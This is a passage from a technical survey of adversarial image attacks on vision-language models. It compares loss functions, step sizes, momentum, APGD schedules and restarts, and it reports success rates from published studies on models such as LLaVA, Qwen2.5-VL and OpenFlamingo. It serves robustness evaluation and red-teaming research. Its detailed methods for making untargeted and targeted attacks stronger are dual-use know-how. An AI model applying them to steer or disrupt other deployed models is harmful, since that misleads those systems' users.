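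D(x′, z) = (1/m) · [(E₁(x′) − E₁(z))² + … + (Eₘ(x′) − Eₘ(z))²]

An untargeted attack sets z to the clean image and raises D. A targeted attack sets z to a picture of what the attacker wants the model to describe and lowers D. Neither attack needs a question or an answer.

Mei and colleagues compared the effect and computing time of the attacks on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. For captions of photographs from COCO, a standard dataset, they estimated that APGD through the full model would take 25.5 hours and lower the CIDEr score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 115.5 to 13.1. Their encoder attack, with 100 steps at 4/255, took 8.5 hours and lowered it to 7.1. On questions about text in pictures, the encoder attack lowered the score from 37.1 to 10.1, and APGD lowered it to 8.1. An attacker with enough computing time still benefits from access to the language model. An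 ensemble of full-model attacks lowered the caption score to 3.1 in an estimated 41.9 hours and the question score to 0.0 in an estimated 37.8 hours.

Changing the embedding helps only if the change reaches the language model. Mei and colleagues prove that it does when the projector is a single matrix W. If the encoder's output moves by a distance Δ, the language model's input moves by at least σΔ, where σ is the smallest singular value of W, the least factor by which W stretches any vector. They measured σ at about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5, but that model's projector has two layers with a nonlinear function between them, so the proof does not strictly apply to it. The language model may also give the same answer even when its input changes.

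The choice of vectors matters more in practice. A CLIP encoder outputs one vector for each image patch and one, the class token, that summarises the whole image. CLIP compares the class token with text, but models such as LLaVA typically pass only the patch vectors to the language model. At 4/255, Mei and colleagues' attack on the class token left a caption score of 25.5, while the same attack on the patch vectors left 7.1. Attacking both left 10.5, so adding the class token diverted part of the perturbation from the vectors that LLaVA uses.

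The scores of 10.8 and 70.0 at the start of this section come from cosine similarity and Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, respectively. Euclidean distance left a score of 46.9. Mei and colleagues suggest that a Euclidean loss can concentrate the change in a few dimensions that the projector is insensitive to. They conclude that cosine similarity works best on every dataset and at every budget, but on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, Kullback–Leibler divergence left a lower score at 4/255 (33.2) than cosine similarity did (38.4). The ranking may also not hold elsewhere, since Zini and colleagues' squared-error loss worked well in untargeted attacks on four other models, although at larger budgets.

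### The match between an image and a text

For a CLIP-type model with image vector u and text vector v, the loss is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In an attack on CLIP itself, this loss acts directly on the scores that determine the model's answer. The text stays fixed, so the attacker computes its vector only once, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the image encoder. A targeted attack with this loss needs only a sentence, whereas one based on embedding distance needs a suitable target image.

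Raising the similarity to a chosen text is not quite enough if the original text still matches better. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, handle both texts in one loss, which the attacker minimises:

L = γ · max(s_clean − s_target, 0) − s_target

Here s_target and s_clean are the image's similarities to the chosen and the original text, and γ is a weight. While the image is more similar to the original text, the gradient also pushes it away from that text. Once the image is more similar to the chosen text, the first term is zero and the attack only raises s_target. Cao and colleagues add a cross-entropy loss on generated text with the same structure, so an attack can belong to more than one row of the table.

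The text can also be an answer. *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines the image and the question into one embedding and takes sign steps that lower this embedding's similarity to the embedding of the answer. The attack keeps the image that gives the lowest similarity.

Against a generative VLM, a match loss has the same weakness as a loss on the class token, since it changes the patch vectors only indirectly. It also requires a text encoder trained together with the image encoder. Wang and colleagues could not run their match loss on mPLUG-Owl2 because no such text encoder exists for its vision encoder.

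### Losses tied to one question

Many attacks compute every gradient with the same question. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), for example, defines its PGD loss with a fixed prompt. The attack may fail on another question, because a pixel change that makes one answer less likely can have no effect on a second answer or make it more likely.

Suppose three pixel values raise the loss on one question with slopes of 3, 1 and 1, and the loss on another with slopes of 1, −3 and 1. A step of size ε made for the first question increases all three values. The first loss rises by 5ε, but the second falls by ε, so the model becomes more confident in that answer. If the attacker averages the two losses, the slopes are 2, −1 and 1, and the step lowers the middle value. The losses then rise by 3ε and 5ε. For K questions, the averaged loss is

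(1/K) · [L(x′, q₁, y₁) + … + L(x′, q_K, y_K)]

and each step needs K gradient computations.

*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) investigated whether a single image could mislead a model on every prompt. In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) repeated its experiments on OpenFlamingo with "unknown" as the chosen answer and tested the images on new prompts. Images made with one prompt succeeded in 28.7% of trials, and images made with several prompts in 61.0%. The original paper's method, CroPA, reached 77.1%. While the image is adjusted to lower the loss, CroPA also perturbs the vectors that represent the prompt to raise it, so the image has to work against increasingly unhelpful prompts. Success still depended on the task, and even with CroPA only 42.0% of captioning prompts produced "unknown". When the chosen answer was "not sure", almost none produced it with any method.

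*QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an untargeted attack that combines many questions with a different loss. Its experiments ran PGD for 20 steps at 8/255 against InstructBLIP, an open VLM, using 32 images with 50 test questions each. The model scored 78.0 on clean images. With the answer loss, attacking one test question lowered the average score over all 50 to 57.1, and attacking all 50 lowered it to 42.4.

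An attacker who does not know the test questions can use unrelated ones and take the model's answers on the clean image as labels. With the answer loss, the model scored 62.8 after an attack using one random question and 54.5 after an attack using 25. The latter score was still about 12 points higher than with the 50 known questions.

QAVA closes most of this gap by attacking the output of the Q-Former, the module that connects InstructBLIP's vision encoder to its language model. The Q-Former reads the image together with the question and passes on 32 vectors. QAVA raises the squared difference between these vectors for the clean and the altered image, averaged over the questions. With ten random questions, it gave a score of 44.9, close to the result of the answer loss with 50 known questions. The attack took 387 seconds instead of 7,788 and used 6.3 GB of memory instead of 32.6 GB.

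Most of the improvement came from changing the loss rather than from averaging over questions. With the Q-Former loss, a single random question lowered the score to 45.7, and 25 questions lowered it to 44.1, a difference hardly larger than the variation between runs. Averaging mattered much more for the answer loss. On two of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested, both versions of BLIP-2, the answer loss with 25 random questions did more damage than QAVA with ten. Zhang and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation of why irrelevant questions work.

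The answer loss is no longer at a disadvantage if the evaluation uses only the question that the attacker used. On VizWiz, a dataset with one question per image, an attack with the answer loss on that question lowered the score from 33.1 to 10.5, and QAVA lowered it to 10.7 without using the question.

Wang and colleagues compared every kind of loss on Otter, another open model, with ten prompts for each task. The budget was 8/255, and people judged whether the answers were wrong. The table gives the share of successful attacks.

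| Loss | Captions | General questions | Detailed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (slight random noise) | 8.9% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Answer, through the whole model | 81.2% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| Match with a caption | 86.0% | 31.5% | 65.7% |
| Distance from the clean embedding | 88.4% | 69.8% | 78.4% |

The losses look almost equally good on captions, but on general questions, such as whether there is a pen in the image, the answer loss barely beats random noise. Testing only captions would hide this difference. Optimising an answer loss for one question but reporting results on others may make a model look more robust than it is.

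### A loss with no slope at the clean image

Using the untargeted embedding distance as the loss causes a problem at the first step of BIM and MI-FGSM, but not of PGD. Both start from the clean image, so the distance between the clean and adversarial embeddings is zero. That is the minimum possible distance, so if the distance function is smooth, its gradient there is also zero.

The chain rule gives the same result. Leaving out the constant 1/m, the gradient of the squared distance is

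∇‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² = 2 · J(x′)ᵀ · (E(x′) − E(x))

where J(x′) is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. When x′ = x, the last bracket is zero, and so is the whole gradient, however sensitive the encoder may be. The sign of zero is zero, so BIM takes a step of length zero, computes the same gradient again and returns the clean image after any number of steps. Cosine similarity between the two embeddings has the same problem, because it is at its maximum of 1.

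MI-FGSM also fails here. It divides the gradient by its norm, and both are zero. This produces invalid numbers unless the code adds a small constant to the denominator, in which case the accumulator stays at zero. With that constant, VMI-FGSM can produce a nonzero update at its second step because it also uses gradients at random neighbours.

PGD starts from a random point near the clean image, so it usually has a nonzero gradient from the first step. Suppose an image has two pixels with changes a and b, as fractions of ε, and the squared distance between embeddings is (2a + b)². The slopes with respect to a and b are 4(2a + b) and 2(2a + b), which are both zero at the clean image. If PGD starts at a = 0.3 and b = −0.2, the slopes are 1.6 and 0.8, so it raises both pixels until they reach the limit at a = b = 1, where the squared distance is 9. If it starts at a = −0.3 and b = 0.2, it lowers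 both pixels and reaches the same distance at a = b = −1.

Very slight starting noise is enough, as long as rounding doesn't erase it. Near the clean image, the gradient is proportional to the noise, but the sign function discards its scale, so the attack still takes full steps. NVIDIA's PaliGemma example converts its inputs to a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, or one brightness level. Noise of a millionth would disappear from almost every pixel in that range. Rounding errors can also make BIM leave the clean image by accident. If the code computes the clean embedding slightly differently from the adversarial one, the two differ by tiny errors, and the sign function turns the resulting gradient into full steps.

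With other losses, the clean image is normally a usable starting point. A targeted embedding loss compares two different pictures, and a match loss compares an image with a text, so neither is at its minimum there. The cross-entropy of the correct answer has zero slope only in special cases, such as when the model is completely certain. But a loss that compares the model's entire output distribution with its distribution on the clean image does have zero slope at the clean image, because the two distributions are identical there.

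Experience with classifiers can hide the problem. In *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), a classifier's accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack was 43.2% with a random start and 43.27% with a start at the clean image, so the start hardly mattered for that loss. The software library *Torchattacks* (2020) makes the random start optional in its PGD. If an evaluator turns it off and replaces the usual loss with an embedding distance, the attack can return the original image, and the model will appear perfectly robust. A comparison of BIM and PGD would then show a large gap caused only by the starting point.

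Published encoder attacks avoid starting with a zero gradient, though the papers often don't mention the problem. Wang and colleagues begin with Gaussian noise, and Zhang and colleagues with a random perturbation. Zini and colleagues start their targeted attack at the clean image but add Gaussian noise with a scale of 10⁻⁶ before the untargeted one. They don't explain the noise, but without it the untargeted gradient would be zero.

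### An encoder-only attack on four open models

Zini and colleagues tested how well attacks work when they use only the vision encoder. They took 1,000 ImageNet images and paired each with another, randomly chosen image from the dataset as its target. Most pairs had nothing in common, so an attack might have to make the encoder represent a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. The untargeted attacks used the same 1,000 images without the targets. Every attack ran for 50 iterations.

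Each VLM then described the adversarial image in one sentence, and a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged whether the attack had succeeded. A targeted attack succeeded if the description matched the target image in meaning, and an untargeted attack succeeded if it differed in meaning from the description of the original. The table gives average success rates over four runs, with budgets converted to fractions of 255.

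| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Targeted: 13/255 | Targeted: 26/255 | Targeted: 51/255 | Untargeted: 13/255 | Untargeted: 26/255 | Untargeted: 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
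| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% |

Attacking only an encoder with 1.6% of FastVLM's parameters spoiled nearly all of the model's descriptions and steered more than a quarter of them to an unrelated picture. The encoder-only attack used 13–16% of the memory of an 80 GB graphics processor, compared with 44–47% for an attack through the full model. On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds per image, whereas the full-model attack ran for more than 20 minutes without success. Zini and colleagues do not say how they configured the full-model attack or how many images they tried, so its failure is weak evidence about which loss is stronger.

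The untargeted rates lack a baseline because Zini and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size. The judge compares two sentences, and a model may describe the same picture differently after a harmless change. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on Otter, slight noise made 8.9% of captions count as successful attacks. A similar rate here would leave most of the effect intact, but differences of a few points between models would mean little.

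Granite-Vision's highest targeted attack success rate, 47.1%, required a perturbation budget of 26/255. The 26/255 and 51/255 budgets both exceed Kurakin and colleagues' 16/255 limit for slight noise, so only the 13/255 results fit the paper's description of the perturbations as imperceptible.

It is also unclear which algorithm produced these numbers. The text names I-FGSM, another name for BIM, but both pseudocode listings subtract α times the gradient itself, without the sign function, and the paper does not give α. If the code used the sign, only the listings are wrong. If it followed the listings, the strength of the attack depended on the scale of each encoder's gradients, so the same α could be adequate for one model and far too small for another. The untargeted attack would also have started very slowly. To grow from 10⁻⁶ to the smallest budget of 0.05 in 50 steps, the perturbation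 would have to increase by about 24% per step on average.

This uncertainty matters most for Phi-3.5-Vision, which Zini and colleagues describe as highly robust to targeted attacks. Its success rate stays at about 2% as the budget rises from 13/255 to 51/255. The larger budget allows every image the smaller one does and many more, so the flat rate could mean that the additional images don't help or that the attack never reached them. The attack could have missed them because its steps were too small or because its loss used the wrong layer, which is a real possibility because Zini and colleagues had to adapt their code to each encoder's structure. The judge might even accept about 2% of unrelated pairs by mistake, in which case the attack may have had no targeted effect.

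The untargeted results show that Phi-3.5-Vision's descriptions are easy to disrupt, but its embeddings may still be hard to steer to a chosen point, as a targeted attack requires. To tell whether the model resisted the attack or the optimisation failed, readers would need to know how close each adversarial embedding came to its target, but the paper reports only whether the final descriptions matched.

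## Setting the budget, step size, number of steps, start and momentum

Two attacks with the same update rule and loss can differ greatly in strength because the evaluator also chooses the budget ε, the step size α, the number of steps T, the starting image and, for MI-FGSM, the decay factor μ. These settings interact. For example, halving the step size can prevent a ten-step attack from using its full budget but may make little difference over 1,000 steps.

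### The budget

The budget determines what an evaluation measures, so it is not a setting to tune for the best result. Dong and colleagues ran their main experiments at 16/255. Attacks on VLMs often use 8/255, including those of Wang and colleagues and the targeted transfer attack that Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chain of Attack*.

Raising the budget ε adds to the images an attack can choose from and removes none, so the best possible attack cannot get weaker. If a measured success rate falls as ε grows, the attack is missing adversarial images that are still within the budget. Dong and colleagues saw this on Inception v3, where the white-box success rate of FGSM fell at large budgets, while BIM and MI-FGSM soon reached 100%.

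A curve that flattens as ε grows is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that their attack on LLaVA improved as ε rose from 1/255 to 8/255, but that larger budgets did not necessarily help. Xie and colleagues scored their attack by the similarity between the victim's caption and the chosen text. Increasing ε from 8/255 to 32/255 raised this score only from 75.2 to 75.7 on Unidiffuser, a model that generates both images and text, and from 48.7 to 49.3 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. As with the flat rate for Phi-3.5-Vision, it is unclear whether the attack used the larger budget. Recording the size of the final perturbation helps to settle this. If a run at 32/255 changes no pixel by more than 8/255, the flat curve reflects the step size or the number of steps more than the model.

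### How far a pixel can travel

With ε = 16/255 and α = 1/255, a pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step takes 16 steps to get from the clean image to the edge of the budget, and 32 if it starts at the opposite edge. T steps can move a value by at most αT, so the ratio αT/ε shows how much of the budget an attack can use. To ensure that every pixel value can reach either edge, the ratio must be at least 1 for an attack that starts from the clean image and at least 2 for one that starts at a random point. The table gives the ratio for several published settings.

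| Attack | ε | α | T | Start | αT/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, Kurakin and colleagues | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | clean | 1.25 |
| PGD on digits, Mądry and colleagues | 76.5/255 | 2.55/255 | 40 | random | 1.33 |
| PGD on small colour images, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | random | 1.75 |
| MI-FGSM, Dong and colleagues | 16/255 | 1.6/255 | 10 | clean | 1 |
| PGD baseline, Long and colleagues | 4/255 | 0.4/255 | 10 | random | 1 |
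| PGD, Xie and colleagues | 8/255 | 1/255 | 100 | random | 12.5 |
| PGD, Wang and colleagues | 8/255 | 1/255 | 1,000 | Gaussian noise | 125 |

Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in brightness levels. At 16/255 both expressions give 20, four more than a pixel value needs to reach the edge of the budget. A pixel value can therefore take two steps the wrong way and two back, and still just reach it.

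MI-FGSM usually sets α = ε/T, so a pixel value reaches the edge of the ε budget only if all T steps move it in the same direction. Each step the wrong way leaves it another 2ε/T short. If the gradient's sign were random at each step, BIM with this rule would typically move a pixel value by ε/√T, which is 0.32ε for T = 10 and 0.1ε for T = 100. Adding steps under this rule therefore shrinks the perturbation wherever the gradient is unstable.

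Setting the step size to α = ε/T complicates comparisons between BIM and MI-FGSM, because a pixel's change reaches the limit ε only if all T steps move it in the same direction. Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations and found that momentum made the direction steadier. They add that steadier directions give the perturbation a larger ℓ₂ norm, which may itself help it transfer. Some of the apparent benefit of momentum may therefore come from using more of the budget. Running BIM with larger steps, clipped to the budget, would show how much.

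The same rule weakens PGD more. Long and colleagues give it ten steps of 0.4/255 on a budget of 4/255. Suppose a pixel value should move up at every step. From a uniformly random start, it reaches the upper edge of the interval only if it began in the upper half, and its average final change is 0.75ε. With the same steps from the clean image, it would reach ε. A PGD baseline with these settings is weaker than it needs to be because of its small steps, not the random start itself.

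The ratio of 1.33 for digits is enough for most pixels even with a random start, because these images are mostly pure black and pure white. A black pixel can only become lighter, so its allowed interval is ε wide instead of 2ε, and 30 steps are enough to cross it. Photographs have few such pixels. In another experiment, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps with α = 2.5ε/T, so that the attack could reach the boundary from any starting point and still move along it. At that setting a pixel value can cross the whole interval in 80 steps, leaving 20, so the formula is a sensible default for a fixed step size.

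If the steps are too small or too few, the loss is usually still rising when the run ends, and many pixels have not reached the limit of the budget even though their gradients keep the same sign. Low numerical precision can make this worse. In the 16-bit format of NVIDIA's PaliGemma example, adding 0.4/255 to a stored pixel in the brighter half of the range leaves it unchanged. Keeping the image itself in a 32-bit format avoids this problem.

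### Why a fixed step ends by bouncing

Steps that are too large cause a different failure. Suppose the loss depends on a single pixel value, whose change d is measured in brightness levels:

L(d) = −(d − 5.3)²

The best change is 5.3 levels, within a budget of 8. With α = 2, BIM moves from 0 to 2, 4 and 6. The slope is negative at 6 and positive at 4, so the attack then alternates between the two. After 1,000 steps it is no closer to 5.3 than it was after three. It ends at 6 if T is odd and at 4 if T is even, so adding one step can lower the final loss.

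This happens because the sign function keeps the step at full length however small the slope becomes. Suppose the attacker instead returns to the best point and halves the step whenever the loss falls. The attack again reaches 6, tries 4 and rejects it. With a step of 1, it moves to 5 and then rejects 6. With a step of 0.5, it moves to 5.5 and rejects 5, and with a step of 0.25 it reaches 5.25. After nine trial steps, the error is 0.05 levels.

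Shrinking the step too early is also a mistake. If the attacker halved it after every move, the steps would be 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. Their sum never exceeds 4, so the attack would stop short of 5.3. The steps have to become small while their sum stays large enough to cover the distance. A schedule such as α/√t, which is common in convergence proofs, meets both conditions.

A pixel doesn't bounce if the loss keeps rising up to the edge of the budget, because the clip holds the value there, so a large step does no harm. Bouncing is a greater problem when the loss is best at an interior point, as it often is when a targeted attack tries to match an embedding. Because all pixels move at once, their overshoots add up. In the earlier example of an image with 150,528 values, each with a slope of magnitude 0.001 on the 0 to 1 scale, one sign step of 1/255 shifts the output by 0.59. If the attack has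 to raise that output by exactly 5, eight steps raise it by 4.72 and nine by 5.31, and the increase then alternates between these two values. An attack that only has to raise the output as far as possible doesn't have this problem.

Long and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that sign-based methods can miss the optimum even on some convex losses, which have no poor local optima. They also plot the loss of BIM against that of their own method, AdaMSI-FGM, on the image classifier ResNet-34. BIM's loss levels off at a worse value than AdaMSI-FGM reaches. The plot is consistent with the argument about step size but doesn't isolate the effect of step size, because AdaMSI-FGM both replaces the sign with an adaptive step and adds momentum. Tao and colleagues address the same weakness with a decaying step size.

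If the attack keeps the best image found so far instead of the last one, the result no longer depends on where the run stops. This adds almost no computation, since the attack already computes the loss at every step. Reaching values between 4 and 6 still requires smaller steps.

### How Auto-PGD chooses its steps

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with very large steps and halves them when progress stalls. For an ℓ∞ budget, each iteration first computes a PGD step and then mixes it with the previous movement:

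z(t+1) = Π{x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y))}

x(t+1) = Π{x(t) + 0.75 · (z(t+1) − x(t)) + 0.25 · (x(t) − x(t−1))}

The first iteration has no previous movement, so it uses the PGD step alone. The initial step size is 2ε, the full width of the allowed interval, so one step can move a pixel value from any starting point to either edge.

Suppose ε is 8 levels, a value has just moved from 4 to 8, and its gradient is now negative. The PGD step would move it from 8 to −8, a change of −16. The update adds three quarters of that change (−12) and a quarter of the previous change (+1), so the value ends at −3. If the value had stayed at 8 in the previous step, the momentum term would be zero and it would end at −4.

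APGD decides whether to halve the step only at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, it halves α if either condition holds:

- the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint
- since the previous checkpoint, neither the step size nor the best loss has changed

For example, if the loss rose in only 15 of the first 22 steps, the share is 68% and APGD halves the step size. The second condition covers runs in which the loss rises often but doesn't exceed its previous maximum. Whenever APGD halves the step size, it restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. When the run ends, it outputs the best image it has found.

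The gaps between checkpoints shrink from 22 steps to 6, so APGD explores with large steps for longer than it refines with small ones. With ε = 16/255, the step size starts at 32/255. Halving it at each of the seven checkpoints up to step 93 would bring it to 0.25/255. APGD halves it fewer times when the loss is smooth and keeps rising.

The evaluator has to choose the number of steps, T, in advance because the checkpoints are fractions of T. A run set to 1,000 steps reaches its first checkpoint at step 220, so if it is stopped after 100 steps, its step size stays at 2ε throughout. This makes it much cruder than a run set to 100 steps. The title's "parameter-free" refers to the step size, and the evaluator still chooses the budget, loss, number of steps and number of restarts.

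Croce and Hein compared APGD with fixed-step PGD at several step sizes, with and without momentum. The loss and accuracy curves of the fixed-step attacks flattened early, while APGD kept improving and generally ended with a higher loss and lower classifier accuracy. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, PGD reached a much lower loss without momentum than with it. These experiments used classifiers. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) attacked three open VLMs through the figures of scientific papers, and APGD again beat fixed-step PGD.

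### What the decay factor remembers

In MI-FGSM's accumulator, a gradient that is k steps old has weight μᵏ. At μ = 0.9, a gradient keeps about 35% of its weight after ten steps and about 0.003% after 100. At μ = 0.5, it keeps only 0.1% after ten steps, and at μ = 1 it keeps all of it.

Dong and colleagues chose μ = 1 after testing values from 0 to 2 on Inception v3, with ten steps and a budget of 16/255. The success rate on other models rose from μ = 0, where the attack is BIM, to a peak near μ = 1 and then fell. It may have fallen because a larger μ gives too much weight to the early gradients. At μ = 2, the first gradient counts 512 times as much as the tenth, and more than all nine later gradients together if their entries are equally large. The direction is then nearly fixed after the first step, and the attack approaches FGSM split into ten smaller steps.

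A value that works for ten steps may not suit several hundred. Suppose the normalised gradient of a pixel value is +c for n steps and −c afterwards. With μ = 1 the accumulator reaches nc, and it takes n opposing gradients to bring it back to zero and one more to make it negative. With μ below 1, the accumulator can never exceed c/(1 − μ), so the delay has an upper limit. Solving for the number m of opposing gradients gives

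m > ln(2 − μⁿ) / (−ln μ)

The table shows how many steps pass before the pixel reverses.

| The gradient was steady for | μ = 0.9 | μ = 0.99 | μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| 100 steps | 7 | 49 | 101 |
| 300 steps | 7 | 67 | 301 |

In a 300-step run with μ = 1, a pixel whose gradient changes sign halfway through never reverses direction, whereas with μ = 0.9 it reverses seven steps after the sign change.

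How much this matters depends on the step size. The same lock occurs in a ten-step run if the gradient flips after the fifth step. But with α = ε/T, even an immediate reversal would only have returned the pixel to its clean value, whether the run has ten steps or 300. Both runs cover the same distance, so keeping every past gradient at full weight may be as reasonable in one as in the other. With a fixed step of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255, however, a pixel in the 300-step run would have had time to cross to the opposite edge many times, and the accumulator is dominated by gradients from images that the attack left long ago. The risk comes from lengthening the run without changing either α or μ.

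This is derived from the update rule under a simplified pattern of gradients, and Dong and colleagues' experiments do not test it. They varied μ only at ten steps, and they varied the number of steps only up to ten. For the targeted attack contest, they kept μ = 1 and ran 40 steps for budgets below 8/255 and 20 for larger ones. They won, so μ = 1 can work well at 40 steps, but they do not report how a smaller μ would have done.

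A simple diagnostic is to compare the signs of the accumulator with those of the current gradient. To a first approximation, one step changes the loss by

α · (sum of |gᵢ| where the signs agree − sum of |gᵢ| where they differ)

where gᵢ is the current derivative for pixel value i. If the second sum overtakes the first, momentum is carrying the image downhill. A short descent may help the attack out of a poor local maximum, but a loss that peaks early and then falls for the rest of the run suggests that μ is too high. An attacker who wants transfer should also check the images on a second model, since the setting with the highest loss on the surrogate need not transfer best.

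Optimisation theory does not supply a better constant. Long and colleagues point out that some convergence proofs for momentum methods require a parameter that falls towards 0 during the run, while others require one that rises towards 1. In practice, most attacks keep it constant. Their AdaMSI-FGM sets it from the gradients:

βₜ = sₜ₋₁ / (sₜ + 1), where sₜ = λ^(t/2) · ‖∇L(x(t), y)‖₁

It multiplies the previous movement by βₜ, as heavy-ball momentum does. With their setting of λ = 0.6, the factor λ^(t/2) is 0.08 after ten steps and about 10⁻¹¹ after 100. Unless the gradients grow enormously, momentum has almost no effect by then and can't cause the kind of lock described above. Their transfer experiments used only ten steps, so they show little about whether fading momentum is better in long runs.

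### How many steps are enough

Two papers report how the number of PGD steps affects attacks on VLMs, both with a budget of 8/255. Xie and colleagues made adversarial images using CLIP as the surrogate and tested them on Unidiffuser. The average similarity between Unidiffuser's captions and the chosen texts was 40.2 for clean images, 61.8 after 10 steps, 73.7 after 50 and 75.2 after 100. Similarity rose by about 2.2 points per step over the first 10 steps, 0.3 over the next 40 and 0.03 over the last 50. It was highest at 100 steps, the largest number they tried, so the optimum may be higher than 100.

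Wang and colleagues ran their untargeted attack, VT-Attack, for 1,000 steps. On LLaVA, more steps generally made the captions match the image less well, but the gains shrank beyond 800. Both attacks used the same budget and nominal step size, but VT-Attack kept improving long after Xie and colleagues' curve had nearly flattened.

The distance a pixel value can travel explains only part of this. With steps of 1/255, a value can cross the whole interval in 16 steps, so a 10-step run from a random start leaves some values short of the edge. Runs of 100 and 800 steps are both far longer than that. It is also unclear which step Xie and colleagues used. Their formula multiplies the gradient by 1, without a sign function. Their code listing takes the sign of the gradient and multiplies it by a variable, alpha, which also sets the weight of the image relative to its caption and equals 0.3 in their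 best run on Unidiffuser. The listing also starts from the clean image, while the text describes a random start. If the code ran as printed, with the step measured in brightness levels, ten steps would move a value by at most 3 of the 8 levels allowed, and reaching the edge would take 27 steps. The low score at 10 steps would then be partly due to the run ending before values could reach the edge.

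The losses differ even more than the step counts. VT-Attack sums three terms. The first pushes the patch vectors away from their clean values, the second pushes them away from the centres of the clusters they form in the clean image, and the third reduces the match between image and caption. Xie and colleagues raise the adversarial image's similarity to a chosen image and text and lower its similarity to the original ones. At every step, a captioning model describes the current image and the new caption enters the loss, so the objective changes during the run.

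The number of steps BIM needs depends on the loss, even when the budget, step size and best image stay the same. Let a and b be the changes to two pixels as fractions of ε, and let α = ε/8. If the loss is a + b, both slopes are always positive and BIM reaches the best point, a = b = 1, in eight steps. If the loss is 3a + 2ab − b, the best point is the same, but BIM needs 17 steps. The slope for b is now 2a − 1, so b falls to −0.5 before a reaches 0.5, and then has to rise to 1. After ten steps, the loss is 3.125 out of a possible 4. The second loss takes longer because the right direction for one pixel depends on how far the other has moved, and a real VLM has many thousands of such dependencies.

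The measure of success also matters, because a caption can change completely while the loss is still rising slowly, or stay the same while the loss rises fast. In transfer attacks, more steps can lower the success rate. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of BIM steps from 1 to 10, success on other classifiers gradually fell. In Xie and colleagues' targeted attack, however, transfer scores kept rising up to 100 steps. Long and colleagues also note that targeted attacks benefit from more iterations, though they use ten for untargeted transfer.

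A published step count is therefore a starting point at most. An evaluator can run the attack on a small sample of images for much longer than seems necessary, record the loss and success rate at each step, and choose a number of steps beyond which neither improves. With α = ε/T or APGD, each value of T needs its own run, because T also affects the size of the earlier steps.

### Restarts or longer runs

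An evaluator with extra computation can lengthen each run or repeat it from new random points. For example, 320 gradient computations allow one run of 320 steps or ten runs of 32. With ε = 16/255 and α = 1/255, more than ten runs would not make sense, because a pixel value may need 32 steps to move from one edge of its allowed range to the other. Larger steps would allow more restarts, but pixel values would bounce more coarsely.

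Restarts are useful when the outcome for an image depends on where the run begins. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then R runs succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴿ

You can't tell from an average success rate of 50% how much restarts would add. If each run has a 50% chance of succeeding on every image, ten runs succeed on 99.9% of images. If the attack always succeeds on half of the images and never on the rest, ten runs still succeed on only 50%. Two or three restarts on a sample of images are enough to see which case is closer. More restarts are worthwhile if the attack succeeds on different images each time.

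Mądry and colleagues tried both more steps and more restarts against their PGD-trained digit classifier. With 40 steps, its accuracy was 93.2% after one run and 90.4% after twenty. With 100 steps, it was 91.8% after one run and 89.3% after twenty. Lengthening the single run from 40 to 100 steps removed 1.4 points for 60 extra gradients per image, while adding 19 more 40-step runs removed 2.8 points for 760. Extra steps were therefore the better use of computation at first, but restarts still found failures that one long run had missed. The figures do not include a comparison at equal computation, such as eight runs of 100 steps against twenty of 40.

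Zini and colleagues' encoder attack on Qwen2.5-VL takes 100 seconds per image, so 20 runs would take 33 minutes per image, or 23 days for 1,000 images on one processor. Most of these runs can be skipped, because only the images that have survived every earlier run need another. If the first run succeeds on 93.7% of images, as Zini and colleagues' untargeted attack did at the smallest budget, rerunning only the failures up to 19 times takes at most 2.2 runs per image on average.

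Repeated runs also give the judge more chances to count a failed attack as a success. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed attacks and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one run for 33% of the images on which all 20 runs failed. Judging only the run with the highest loss avoids this inflation, but may miss a success in a run with a lower loss. In a transfer attack, the attacker has to choose the run by the surrogate's loss unless the victim is available for testing.

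Restarts help BIM and MI-FGSM only if the evaluator adds random noise to the start. An evaluator who adds this noise to an attack with α = ε/T should also increase the step size.

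## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, tried to make OpenFlamingo write a chosen caption for 100 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The attack succeeded on none of them after 10 steps of APGD, and an evaluator who stopped there might have called the model robust. The success rate rose to 12% after 100 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000.

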